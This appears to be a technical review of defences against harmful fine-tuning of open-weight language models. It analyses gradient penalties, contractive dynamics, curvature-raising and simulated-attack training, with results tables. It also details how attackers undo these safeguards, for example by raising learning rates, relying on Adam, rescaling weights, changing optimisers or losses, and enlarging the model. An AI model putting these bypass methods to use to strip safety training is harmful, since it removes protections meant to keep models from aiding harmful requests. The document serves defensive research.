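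Near the top of a hill, the loss is h₀ − ½ax², where x is the distance from the top and a is the curvature. The gradient has length ax, and each attack step multiplies it by 1 + ηa, where η is the learning rate. With ηa = 0.1, it grows tenfold in about 24 steps. Each tenfold reduction in the starting gradient therefore delays the attacker by only about 24 steps, though it takes the defender additional effort. Making the gradient a million times smaller delays the attacker by about 145 steps.

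A saddle, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others, behaves the same way along its downward-curving directions. It can also mislead the defender. If the gradient is 1 along an upward-curving direction and 0.001 along a downward-curving one, its length is almost exactly 1, so a penalty on the length mostly reduces the first component, even though the attacker's long-run progress comes from the second.

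On a plateau that ends in a steep drop, the starting gradient carries no information about the drop. Suppose the plateau has a slope of 0.01, the drop has a slope of 1, and η is 0.1, so each step on the plateau covers a distance of 0.001. If the edge is 0.2 away, the attacker reaches it after 200 steps, having lowered the loss by only 0.002. Another 40 steps then lower it by 4. If the edge is 2 away, the attacker needs 2,000 steps to reach it. The two models have identical gradients at release, and a simulated attack of 64 steps would give identical results for both. Halving the plateau's slope doubles the number of steps needed to cross it, as on the straight slope, but the number of steps this adds can't be calculated without knowing the plateau's width.

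Zloczower and colleagues sketch this third shape to illustrate why defences erode under continued training. They present it as one possible mechanism, not an established property of every defence. They survey fifteen defences and argue that each is built around a limited model of the attacker, such as a bounded change to the weights or a short simulated attack. They argue that nothing enforces the protection once training moves the model outside those limits.

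Theoretical work on a defence called BECON supports the same conclusion. BECON combines a plateau in the harmful loss with poor conditioning, meaning that curvature differs so much between directions that gradient descent makes slow progress. In a theorem by Nguyen and colleagues, who proposed BECON, the convergence gap the defence creates shrinks as the attacker takes more steps. They conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

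### What a longer simulation adds

A defender who simulates K attack steps learns about the loss landscape up to step K. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* tries to quantify how much this helps. Its Proposition 1 concerns a defender who wants the safe-answer loss f to be low after a real attack of T steps but simulates only K. The defender uses the first-order meta-gradient ∇f(θ_K), whereas the correct gradient is the exact derivative of f(θ_T) with respect to the starting weights. The relative error is the length of the difference between these two gradients divided by the length of the correct one.

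The proposition makes these assumptions:

- The real and simulated attackers use plain gradient descent with the same data and the same learning rate η, and K is at most T.
- Along the attack, h is twice continuously differentiable and L-smooth, and f is L_f-smooth.
- Between steps K and T, the harmful gradient is never more than G times as long as the gradient of f.
- The learning rate is below both 1/L and 1/(L_f·G), and the correct gradient is not zero.

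For a small learning rate and a fixed attack length, it then follows that

relative error ≤ η[L·T + L_f·G·(T − K)] + O(η²).

The second term grows with the gap between the real and simulated attacks, so a longer simulation tightens the bound. The first term comes from the first-order approximation and doesn't depend on K, so it remains even if the defender simulates the whole attack.

A relative error below 1 guarantees that a small enough update in the estimated direction improves the defence. At 1 or above there is no guarantee, since a defender who made no update at all would have a relative error of exactly 1. The full version of the bound, without the small-η approximation, is

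(1 − ηL)⁻ᵀ·(1 − ηL_f·G)^−(T−K) − 1.

If ηL and ηL_f·G are both 0.01, this stays below 1 for attacks of up to 34 steps without simulation and up to 68 steps with a full-length simulation. Simulating the attack therefore doubles the guaranteed horizon in this example, but even 68 steps is far shorter than a realistic attack.

With both constants at 0.0001, the bound covers an attack of 2,000 steps. It is 0.49 for one simulated step, 0.45 for 300 and 0.22 for 2,000. But in experiments that varied the simulation length, PATCHER gave little protection at 50 steps and improved quickly up to 300. The bound barely changes over that range, so it probably doesn't explain the improvement. Perhaps 300 steps are enough to reach the kind of weights that a 2,000-step attack passes through, even though they are only 15% of its length.

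A falling upper bound also doesn't show that the actual error falls. Take a single weight x, with h = ½ax² and f = −ln x, so that the attacker pulls x towards zero and the safe-answer loss rises as x shrinks. If ηa = 0.01, each attack step multiplies x by 0.99, and after 100 steps f has become −ln x plus a constant. Its derivative with respect to the starting weight is −1/x, the same as the gradient of f with no simulation. A full simulation of 100 steps would give a gradient 2.73 times too large. As K goes from 0 to 100, the proposition's bound falls from about 6,400 to 1.73, while the true error rises from 0 to 1.73. This example is contrived, and in many landscapes a longer simulation does reduce the error, but establishing that requires experiments or knowledge of the landscape.

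The assumption about G can also make the bound looser as the defence improves. PATCHER trains the model to have a low safe-answer loss at the attacked weights, which should make the gradient of f small there. If the harmful gradient at those weights stays the same length, G has to increase, which loosens the bound.

Proposition 1 doesn't directly cover gradient-norm penalties. It compares estimates of the gradient of f after an attack, while Booster reduces the drop in h over one step. Both problems depend exponentially on curvature and attack length, but the proposition can't be used to rank the two methods.

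### Making the attacker's steps shrink

To protect against an attack of any length, the defender has to prevent the gradient from growing back. On a quadratic, each step multiplies the gradient by I − ηH, so the gradient grows along directions in which the loss curves downwards and shrinks along directions in which it curves upwards, as long as the step does not overshoot. A fourth landscape, in which the attacker falls into a small bowl where the loss is still high, therefore suits the defender better than the other three.

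If the bowl's curvature κ satisfies ηκ = 0.1, each step is 0.9 times as long as the last, and the whole attack covers at most ten times the length of its first step. Over 100 steps, an attack would cover 100 times the length of its first step on a straight slope, and about 138,000 times on a hilltop with equally strong downward curvature. In the bowl, the loss cannot fall by more than ‖g₀‖²/(2κ), so a small starting gradient limits the attack however long it lasts. Extra pushes from noise or harmless examples also do limited damage, because the gradient keeps pulling the weights back toward the bottom of the bowl.

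*Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics* (Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence called CLAMP. It trains the model so that harmful fine-tuning is locally contractive, with each update smaller than the one before. This gives an upper bound on the attacker's progress beyond the simulated steps.

A summary of the method, Papernotes' *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, describes how the limit works. The defender simulates K attack steps and records how far the harmful loss falls. If every later update is at most c times as long as the previous one, with c below 1, a geometric series limits the remaining distance to

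B = ‖u_K‖/(1 − c),

where u_K is the update at step K. The remaining drop in the harmful loss is then at most ‖g_K‖B + ½LB². CLAMP adds this to the drop it observed during the simulation and penalises the total. Further terms push c below a target, increase the curvature along the attacker's path and keep the starting harmful loss high. Without that last term, CLAMP would share the gradient penalty's risk of making the model more harmful to begin with.

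The formula is sensitive to c. The attacker can travel ten more step lengths if c is 0.9, 100 if it is 0.99 and 1,000 if it is 0.999. For a 1,000-step attack, a c of 0.999 gives no tighter a limit than assuming the steps never shrink. If c is 1, the formula gives no limit.

The defender also has to estimate c. According to Papernotes, CLAMP moves the attacked weights slightly in a chosen direction, applies one attack update to both versions and measures how far apart they end up. This avoids computing the Hessian, but it tests only one direction at a time. Suppose an adapter has a million weights, and each attack update shrinks differences to 0.9 of their size in every direction except one, where they grow by a factor of 1.1. Probing a random direction would give an estimate of 0.9000002, even though a difference in the remaining direction would grow tenfold every 24 steps. The attack may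 never move the weights in that direction, but the defender couldn't tell from the estimate that differences there would grow.

A more basic limitation is that contraction describes a particular attack on a particular landscape. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested what happens when the real attack differs from the simulated one. (Chris Thomas is a co-author of both this paper and the CLAMP paper.) They fine-tuned an image generator to imitate five artists' styles and measured how far the defended model fell short of an undefended one. The CLAMP-defended model's shortfall averaged 29.5% across the artists against the expected attack. It dropped to 21.3% when the attacker used different images of the same style, and to 15.5% when they also rewrote the prompt and slightly altered the images, even though these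 changes didn't make the attack longer.

Another of their tests shows that an attacker can change even the starting gradient without changing the model's outputs. The attacker multiplies some of the weights in each attention layer by ten and divides others by ten, so that the changes cancel exactly. Dividing a weight by ten makes its gradient ten times as large and gives any change to that weight ten times the effect, so plain gradient descent behaves as if the learning rate for that weight were a hundred times higher. A bowl that is contractive at the original learning rate may not be at the higher one. In the tests, which used LoRA, rescaling cut CLAMP's average shortfall from 29.5% to 9.6%.

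So controlling the dynamics extends the guarantee from a few steps to any number, as long as the attacker stays in the bowl, but not to other data or other ways of moving through the weights. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* also aims to trap the attacker in a poor minimum. Its objective limits the loss reduction over several harmful steps to what the local geometry predicts. In effect, the defender trains the model so that local measurements stay informative, at least over the steps the objective covers.

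### The same shortcut in attacks on images

Researchers who defend image classifiers met the same problem earlier. Their attacker changes the image rather than the weights, shifting each pixel by at most ε to make the classifier give a wrong answer. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels to move each pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. To first order, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values in that gradient. When the attack has one step, adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images, is therefore approximately a penalty on the input gradient, just as Booster is approximately a penalty on the weight gradient.

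Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, tested an explicit penalty of this kind on three small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They penalised the gradients of each network's outputs rather than of its loss. Against a single-step attack, the networks trained with a strong penalty classified 45%, 6% and 30% of the digits correctly, at least twice as many as with a weak one. Adversarial training without the penalty reached 96%, 99% and 96%. The penalty probably fell so far short because the step was large. Each pixel could move by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, far enough for the gradient to change along the way.

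Penalising the gradient at both the original picture and the attacked one gave better results. The rationale was that the output must then be almost constant between them. This follows only if the two points are close enough that curvature changes the gradient little between them. If each of the 784 pixels moves by 0.3, the Euclidean distance between the pictures is 8.4, which is far enough for the output to rise and fall again. The same flaw applies to a one-step look-ahead in weight space.

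The high scores for adversarial training also warrant caution, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Within a few epochs of one-step training, accuracy against a multi-step attack can collapse to nearly 0%, while accuracy against the one-step attack rises, sometimes above the accuracy on unaltered pictures. A defender who ran only the one-step test would think the model had improved.

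Their explanation is that the model adapts to the exact length of the training step. After training with pixel shifts of 8/255, one collapsed model did well against one-step attacks of 6/255 but badly against attacks of 2/255. The loss surface had become distorted, with low loss at some distances from the original image and high loss at others. A multi-step attack moves in smaller steps and finds the high-loss region.

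Booster also uses a fixed step length, so it could in principle fail in this way. The harmful loss could be equally high at the start and at the simulated point but lower somewhere nearby. A defender can check for this by measuring the loss at several distances along the harmful gradient.

One-step training for images has since become much more reliable. SORA draws the step length at random, up to a maximum that falls when the loss surface bends and rises when it is nearly straight. To detect bending, Teymourian and colleagues compare the direction of the input gradient before and after the step. This takes almost no extra computation because training already produces both gradients. In one run, the two directions began to agree less about 50 batches before the one-step and multi-step accuracies visibly separated. SORA consistently prevented the collapse on several datasets and network designs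 without retuning. Booster also computes the harmful gradient before and after its step, so a defender could compare the two directions with little extra computation.

It is doubtful how much of this success would carry over to harmful fine-tuning. An image attacker may take a thousand steps but must stay within ε of the original picture, so a good one-step method only has to represent a small, fixed neighbourhood. An attacker with open weights has no such limit, and each further step can move the weights to values the defender never examined.

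In the image literature, defences that merely make the gradient unhelpful are said to rely on gradient masking. The gradient at the starting picture is tiny or misleading, but pictures that fool the model still exist nearby. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that attackers can get around such defences, and Zloczower and colleagues cite this work as a warning for defences against fine-tuning.

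An image classifier's defender can hope that no picture within ε fools the model, but a language model's defender can't hope that no harmful weights exist, because the attacker may change the weights without limit. The defender can only make those weights hard to find, and a small starting gradient makes only the beginning of the search harder. Zloczower and colleagues therefore recommend a check from the image literature, plotting the attack's success against its number of steps to see whether doubling the steps makes it more successful. Carlini and colleagues had pointed out in that literature that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

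## Does a small gradient slow an attacker who chooses the optimiser and learning rate?

A defence that only shrinks every harmful gradient by the same factor does little against an attacker who chooses the training settings. The attacker can compensate by raising the learning rate if they use plain gradient descent, and usually doesn't need to change anything if they use Adam. A small gradient helps much more when the batch also contains harmless examples and someone else chooses the learning rate, as in a hosted service.

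Plain gradient descent moves the weights by −ηg at each step, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient. If the defender scales g down by a factor of 100, an attacker can recover the original step by multiplying η by 100. If g is scaled down by the same factor at every point the attack visits, this recovers the whole original path. Multiplying the loss by 100 instead of η has the same effect.

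The larger learning rate also has to be stable. On a quadratic whose largest curvature is L, gradient descent diverges once the learning rate exceeds 2/L. But shrinking the whole loss a hundredfold also shrinks its curvature a hundredfold, so the largest stable learning rate grows a hundredfold, which is enough to offset the smaller gradient. The attack is harder if the gradient is small at the released weights while the curvature stays high. Even then, a few large initial steps may be enough to leave the region where the gradient is small, and the attacker can then return to the original learning rate.

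### Adam cancels the scale

In Adam, the size of an update follows the learning rate whatever the size of the gradient, as *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) notes. The reason is visible in the update rule that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced. For each weight, the optimiser keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

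vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

The usual values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Both averages start at zero, so Adam divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ to correct the early values. With m̂ and v̂ for the corrected averages, the update is

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η·m̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + ε),

where ε is a small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default, that prevents division by zero. AdamW adds a slight pull of the weights towards zero, which doesn't depend on the gradient.

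If every gradient shrinks by a factor c, then m̂ and √v̂ both shrink by c, and

c·m̂/(c·√v̂ + ε) = m̂/(√v̂ + ε/c).

The factor cancels everywhere except in ε. Reducing the gradient a hundredfold therefore has the same effect as raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶. The table shows the step for one weight with a constant gradient.

| Gradient of the weight | Plain gradient descent step | Adam step |
|---|---|---|
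| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ × η | 0.9999 × η |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ × η | 0.99 × η |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ × η | 0.5 × η |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ × η | 0.01 × η |

Cutting the gradient from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ makes a plain gradient-descent step a hundred times shorter but shortens Adam's step by only 1%. ε has more effect in very large models, where a gradient of the same length is spread over more weights and each entry is smaller. A gradient of length 1, spread evenly over seven billion weights, has entries of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, and a hundredfold reduction would lower Adam's step from 99.9% of η to 92%. The attacker can remove this small effect by choosing a smaller ε.

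Booster's test attacks used AdamW, so uniformly smaller gradients can hardly explain its lower harmful scores. The defence must have changed something else, such as the direction of the harmful gradient, its size relative to the harmless one, or the shape of the loss further from the released weights.

### What survives the rescaling

*Dissecting Adam* (2017) separates each Adam update into a direction, given by the sign of the gradient, and a size, which depends on how much the gradient varies between batches relative to its average. If a defence flips the sign of a gradient entry, Adam's step for that weight reverses, however small the entry is.

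However, Adam cancels some changes of direction. *Unit Scaling* (2023) restates that when ε = 0, multiplying each weight's gradient by its own positive constant doesn't change Adam's training path. Suppose a defence turns the gradient (3, 4) into (0.03, 4). Plain gradient descent now moves almost entirely along the second weight, but Adam's first step is (−η, −η) in both cases.

Variation between batches is a more useful obstacle. If the average harmful gradient shrinks while other gradients in the batch stay the same size, v̂ stays large and the harmful part of the step gets smaller. For example, a batch might contain nine harmless examples and one harmful one. For a particular weight, each harmless gradient is +1 or −1 at random, and the harmful gradient is always +1. The batch gradient then averages 0.1 and √v̂ is about 0.32, so the harmful example moves the weight by about 0.32η per step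 on average. If the defender cuts the harmful gradient to 0.01, the average falls to 0.001 but √v̂ falls only to 0.3. The harmful example then moves the weight by about 0.0033η per step on average, roughly 95 times less.

To restore that drift, the attacker would need a learning rate about 95 times higher, which would also enlarge the updates from harmless examples and probably wreck the model. In a hosted service, the customer may not be able to change the learning rate. An attacker with open weights can leave out the harmless examples, and then the same hundredfold reduction barely slows the attack under Adam. The penalty therefore suits hosted fine-tuning much better than open weights.

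With mixed data, the protection still depends on harmless examples producing gradients on the same weights as harmful ones. Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, so it scales a small gradient back up on weights where only harmful examples produce one. Nguyen and colleagues analyse mixed batches using plain gradient descent, which does not rescale gradients this way, but they ran their tests with AdamW. They also assume that harmless and harmful text depend on the weights in different ways. If the two depend on different individual weights, the small size of harmful gradients relative to harmless ones gives less protection.

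A provider should also keep the learning rate low. In the same tests, Booster's harmful score rose rapidly as the rate increased, even though four out of five examples were harmless.

### Identical outputs, different gradient norms

The gradient norm also depends on how the network happens to store its computation. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, give an example with the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying its input by a positive number a multiplies its output by a, so

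W₂·ReLU(W₁x) = (aW₂)·ReLU(a⁻¹W₁x).

Different sets of weights can compute the same function but have gradients of different lengths. Suppose a two-layer network has one weight per layer, both equal to 1, the input is 1, and the loss has slope 1 with respect to the output. The gradient is (1, 1), with length 1.41. Dividing the first weight by 10 and multiplying the second by 10 leaves the output at 1 but changes the gradient to (10, 0.1), with length about 10. To first order, one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η lowers the loss by 2η with the original weights and by 100η with the rescaled ones. One Adam step lowers it by 2η and 10.1η respectively, so Adam reduces the dependence on how the weights are scaled but doesn't remove it.

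The feed-forward layers in Llama and Qwen models allow the same trade between two of their three matrices. A defender could therefore lower the gradient norm partly by rebalancing layers, without changing what the model has learned. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that an attacker can detect such an imbalance from the size of each layer's weights and reverse it. The rescaling test that weakened CLAMP used a similar symmetry in the attention layers.

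A defender comparing two models can guard against this by multiplying each layer's gradient norm by the norm of its weights. In the example, the product is 1 for both layers in both versions.

### Curvature and the number of steps

Rosati and colleagues, in their analysis of February 2026, start from standard results on how fast optimisers converge. Let D be the distance from the released weights to the point where the attack would settle. If the loss is L-smooth and the attacker uses η = 1/L, plain gradient descent brings the gradient norm below a target τ within about

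(LD/τ)²

steps. On a convex loss, which has no separate valleys to get stuck in, Nesterov's accelerated method comes within τ of the lowest loss after about

D·√(2L/τ)

steps. Both counts rise with curvature and distance, and the gradient at the released weights appears in neither. Strictly, the formulas give numbers of steps that are enough, so they don't prove that an attacker needs that many. But no method that uses only gradients can improve on Nesterov's rate for every convex loss.

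Under this analysis, a defender has three options. The first is to place the model in a poor local minimum that the attacker can't escape, but Rosati and colleagues argue that such minima are rare, hard to find and easy to leave with a noisy optimiser. The second is to increase the distance D, but pre-trained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks. The remaining option is to raise the curvature L, which forces the attacker to use a smaller learning rate.

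A flatter loss lets the attacker take larger stable steps, so Rosati and colleagues consider simple flattening unlikely to work. They allow that it might work if the loss is flat along the harmful direction but steep along others. For example, if the curvature is 0.01 along the harmful direction and 100 along another, a learning rate of 1/100 closes only 0.01% of the remaining harmful distance per step, and halving that distance takes about 6,900 steps. If the curvature were 0.01 everywhere, the attacker could use a learning rate of 100 and cover the whole distance in one step.

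### The learning-rate sweep

Rosati and colleagues tested existing defences by fine-tuning all the weights of eight-billion-parameter Llama models on questions from the biology part of WMDP. They used AdamW with batches of six and stopped each run when it reached 60% accuracy on held-out questions, or after 510 steps. The table gives the average number of steps over three runs, with the final accuracy in brackets. Before the attack, accuracy was 48.2% for the undefended model, 28.2% with NPO, 27.5% with NPO+SAM and 29.0% with TAR.

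| Learning rate | Undefended | NPO | NPO+SAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 93 (60.7%) | 510 (50.6%) | 510 (45.6%) | 510 (30.7%) |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 (65.1%) | 66 (61.3%) | 73 (60.5%) | 126 (60.9%) |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 (61.8%) | 46 (61.2%) | 46 (61.7%) | 76 (62.0%) |
| 10⁻⁵ | 20 (62.9%) | 40 (61.6%) | 43 (62.6%) | 66 (63.8%) |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 (60.9%) | 46 (63.1%) | 63 (65.1%) | 66 (61.8%) |

TAR looks almost unbreakable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but at 10⁻⁵ it delays the attacker by 46 steps compared with no defence. Comparing NPO with NPO+SAM is more informative about flatness, because the sharpness-aware step is meant to be the main difference between them. That step lowered the final accuracy by five percentage points at the lowest learning rate, but from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ it added at most seven steps to the attack, which is within the variation between runs.

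TAR may have withstood the attack at the lowest learning rate, 10⁻⁶, partly because the attack ended after 510 steps, before it had moved the weights far enough. Adam's steps scale with the learning rate, which rose over the first tenth of the run and then fell. If it fell to zero, as it usually does in such schedules, the learning rates over all 510 steps added up to only about 0.00026. The attacks at 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ broke TAR when their sums were between 0.0004 and 0.0005.

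That explanation doesn't work for RepNoise. In a separate test with harmful BeaverTails answers, its model was only 9.8% harmful after 2,597 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but passed 60% after 216 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁶. The slower attack made little progress even though its learning rates added up to more, so a low rate can leave an attacker stuck in a flat region that a higher rate gets through.

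The sweep didn't include Booster or Antibody, so it provides no direct evidence about explicit gradient penalties. It does suggest that the tested defences didn't work by starting with a small gradient, since their gradient norms were often larger than the undefended model's at the start of the attack. In the runs where RepNoise and NPO resisted the attack, the gradient became small later, and the loss stopped changing. Rosati and colleagues suggest that these defences create flat directions specific to the harmful data, and that this flatness is fragile. Before they modified the model, accuracy with NPO+SAM was 41.2% after 510 steps. After they raised the curvature modestly without changing the model's outputs, it reached 61.0% in 70 steps.

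The choice of optimiser had mixed effects. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, Sophia, which adjusts each step using an estimate of curvature, broke TAR in 86 steps, compared with 126 for AdamW. AdaHessian, which also estimates curvature, broke NPO, but every attack on TAR that used it collapsed. These failures give a defender little protection, because an attacker can try several optimisers and keep whichever works.

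### Raising the curvature instead

If flattening the loss lets the attacker take larger steps, a defender could instead make it so sharply curved that no usable step is stable, but it is difficult to train a model to have high curvature. Sakamoto and colleagues trained a small digit-recognition network to increase its curvature while keeping its outputs the same, trying 29 penalty weights and three learning rates. No run came close to the curvature that rescaling the weights is known to produce. The researchers call the approach self-defeating because the defender must use optimisation to find weights that resist it. This objection applies less to a gradient-norm penalty, because gradient descent easily reaches low gradient norms.

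SpecDef, from Rosati and colleagues, requires no training. A weight matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a number α, then adds compensating layers so that the outputs stay the same apart from rounding. Larger singular values raise a lower bound on the Hessian's largest curvature. The calculation for ten layers of a 20-billion-weight model takes under 15 seconds. Even with α at one billion, general benchmark scores changed by no more than about one percentage point.

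With α = 10,000 and five treated layers, every biology relearning attack on the eight-billion-weight model caused it to collapse, meaning that its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubled. Collapse came within about 13 steps on average at all five learning rates, and accuracy stayed near 20%. When the attack was harmful fine-tuning on BeaverTails, some runs avoided collapse at α = 10,000, but all of them caused it at α = 1,000,000, where on average at most 4.3% of answers were harmful.

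A weak SpecDef setting can help the attacker. At α = 1,000 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, harmful fine-tuning reached its stopping point after 33 steps on average, compared with 293 without SpecDef, although at least one of those runs damaged the model. Rosati and colleagues attribute the speed-up to larger gradients. But Adam's step size doesn't depend on the gradient's overall size, so a likelier reason is that a step of the same length changes the outputs more, as in the ReLU example with a = 10.

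SpecDef fails the trainability condition because it also blocks harmless fine-tuning, and its security is limited. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker can reduce the model's largest singular value from M to M^(1/k) by making the model k times larger. Tripling the size would reduce a value of one million to 100. The resources the attacker needs therefore grow linearly with k, while the defender would have to increase M exponentially with k to keep the singular value the same. In a test on a model with 360 million weights and α set to ten million in every layer, undoing the defence raised memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 GB and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

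The theorem assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the network's other components don't amplify signals or curvature much. Under those assumptions, Rosati and colleagues show that only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit, so the result covers any defence that relies on such an increase. They still consider SpecDef useful against accidental loss of safety training.

### The condition number

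The condition number κ of a matrix is the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. For a Hessian, it compares the curvature of the loss in the most and least curved directions. Multiplying the loss by a constant scales both equally, so κ doesn't change. An attacker therefore can't compensate for a high κ by raising the learning rate, as they can for a small gradient.

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, use it to define when a model is protected. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, gradient descent with a suitable constant learning rate satisfies

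‖wₜ − w\*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ·‖w₀ − w\*‖²,

where w\* is the best solution. Raising κ from 10 to 189 increases the number of steps that the bound needs to halve the squared distance from about 7 to about 131.

The justification for the method covers a simple attack called linear probing, in which the attacker freezes the released feature extractor and trains only a linear layer on its outputs. If the extractor is itself a matrix θ and the loss is the squared error, the Hessian for the attacker's weights is proportional to θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX summarises the harmful inputs X. This matrix doesn't depend on the attacker's weights, so the curvature stays the same throughout the attack. A local measurement of curvature therefore describes the whole attack, however long it runs, but a gradient penalty on a language model lacks this property.

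The defender chooses θ to raise the condition number κ on the harmful data and lower it on ordinary data. This is possible only if the two datasets vary most along different directions. If their directions of variation line up perfectly and in the same order, no θ can do both. On a house-price dataset, the method raised the harmful task's condition number 18.9-fold and cut the ordinary task's to about a twentieth of its original value.

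The theory does not cover deep networks, but Zheng and colleagues also tested two image classifiers, still with linear probing. Using car recognition as a stand-in for the harmful task, they found that the condition number rose 2.4-fold for ResNet18 and 7.9-fold for a vision transformer. ResNet18's accuracy on its original task fell from 68.2% to 62.4%, while the transformer's rose by one point. An attacker who also fine-tuned the feature extractor would change the Hessian during the attack, so the condition number measured at release would no longer describe it.

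Even in the linear setting, the protection depends on the attacker using gradient descent. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, and on a squared-error loss it reaches the minimum in one step, whatever the condition number. The house-price task has only 79 input features, so its Hessian is easy to invert. For a language model with billions of trainable weights, nobody can invert the full Hessian, so the attacker has to use approximations that need less computation, such as Sophia's.

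## Which approach holds up better against long attacks?

In the most direct comparison so far, a defence trained against a long simulated attack did much better than Booster's one-step penalty. Its advantage shrank or disappeared when the attacker trained differently from the simulation. TAR, which also simulates attacks, did worst.

### A comparison over 2,000 steps

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* compares PATCHER, which trains against the displacement from a 300-step simulated attack, with Booster, TAR, Vaccine and plain safety training. The experimenters took the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, taught it to follow instructions but not to refuse, then applied each defence. The attacker updated all the weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 school mathematics problems. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged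 over five runs.

| Attacker's harmful data | Test prompts | Plain safety training | Vaccine | Booster | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | AdvBench | 56.0 | 72.6 | 57.4 | 91.2 | 18.2 |
| BeaverTails | BeaverTails | 38.8 | 48.5 | 43.4 | 79.6 | 18.1 |
| BeaverTails | HEx-PHI | 58.6 | 71.7 | 63.9 | 93.5 | 26.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | AdvBench | 70.4 | 78.5 | 68.2 | 92.1 | 37.1 |
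| PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | 29.8 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 72.1 | 18.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | HEx-PHI | 66.6 | 72.3 | 66.5 | 91.0 | 47.8 |
| Toxic-DPO | AdvBench | 76.1 | 84.5 | 77.7 | 97.0 | 71.4 |
| Toxic-DPO | BeaverTails | 25.2 | 36.1 | 29.8 | 76.7 | 15.7 |
| Toxic-DPO | HEx-PHI | 71.1 | 71.1 | 67.9 | 92.8 | 57.3 |

Booster gave no visible protection here. It did worse than plain safety training in six of the nine rows and better by at most 3.2 percentage points in the other three. PATCHER had the lowest score in every row, but its lead was largest when the attacker's harmful data came from BeaverTails, which was also the source of its simulated attacks. With Toxic-DPO data and AdvBench prompts, its lead over plain safety training was smaller than the variation between runs.

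PATCHER also helped larger models, though by a smaller proportion. With BeaverTails as the attacker's data, it lowered the average success rate across the three sets of prompts from 51.1% to 20.9% on the 1.5-billion-weight model, from 54.4% to 28.2% on Qwen3-4B and from 76.8% to 46.0% on Llama-3-8B. Booster's average was within four percentage points of plain safety training's on all three models.

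The 2,000-step attack was less extreme than its length suggests. With batches of four and 20% harmful data, it processed 1,600 harmful examples, counting repeats, which is fewer than the 2,000 in Booster's own default test. Booster did well in that test, but the attacker there used LoRA rather than full-parameter training. PATCHER's simulated attacks contained only harmful examples, so their 300 steps processed 1,200 of them, three quarters as many as the real attack in only 15% as many steps.

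PATCHER kept its lead when the attacker ran more steps on the same dataset, but its protection weakened as the dataset grew. The experimenters suspect that larger datasets produce more varied attack paths. An attacker with open weights can collect more data, so testing only with extra passes over the same 1,000 examples doesn't fully test resistance to long attacks.

### When the attacker trains differently

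PATCHER's simulated attacks used the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size as the default test. The experiments then varied the attacker's settings one at a time. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over the three sets of prompts.

| Attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B | Plain safety training | Booster | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 51.1 | 54.9 | 88.1 | 20.9 |
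| Learning rate doubled | 57.3 | 58.3 | 89.4 | 44.7 |
| Learning rate five times as high | 79.9 | 82.4 | 90.4 | 64.4 |
| Learning rate ten times as high | 70.2 | 69.7 | 80.4 | 59.1 |
| Different optimiser (RMSProp) | 55.7 | 55.1 | 88.3 | 44.9 |
| General instructions as the harmless data | 48.8 | 70.7 | 85.2 | 42.8 |
| Harmful examples all at the end | 44.5 | 63.5 | 87.7 | 30.8 |
| Different training loss (average of four attacks) | 36.3 | 73.2 | 84.0 | 36.2 |

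Doubling the learning rate more than doubled PATCHER's score and left it only about 13 points ahead of plain safety training. Changing the loss removed its advantage. PATCHER had been trained to give safe answers after one kind of training, and the changed losses moved the weights in directions this had not covered. Booster did even worse under the changed losses, so these results are no reason to prefer the gradient penalty.

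PATCHER's lead over Booster also shrank under LoRA attacks. At the default learning rate and rank 32, PATCHER, Booster and plain safety training all stayed at or below 1.3%, so there was little harm to prevent. At five times that learning rate, PATCHER reached 61.0% at rank 32 and 63.3% at rank 128, compared with 62.7% and 74.2% for Booster.

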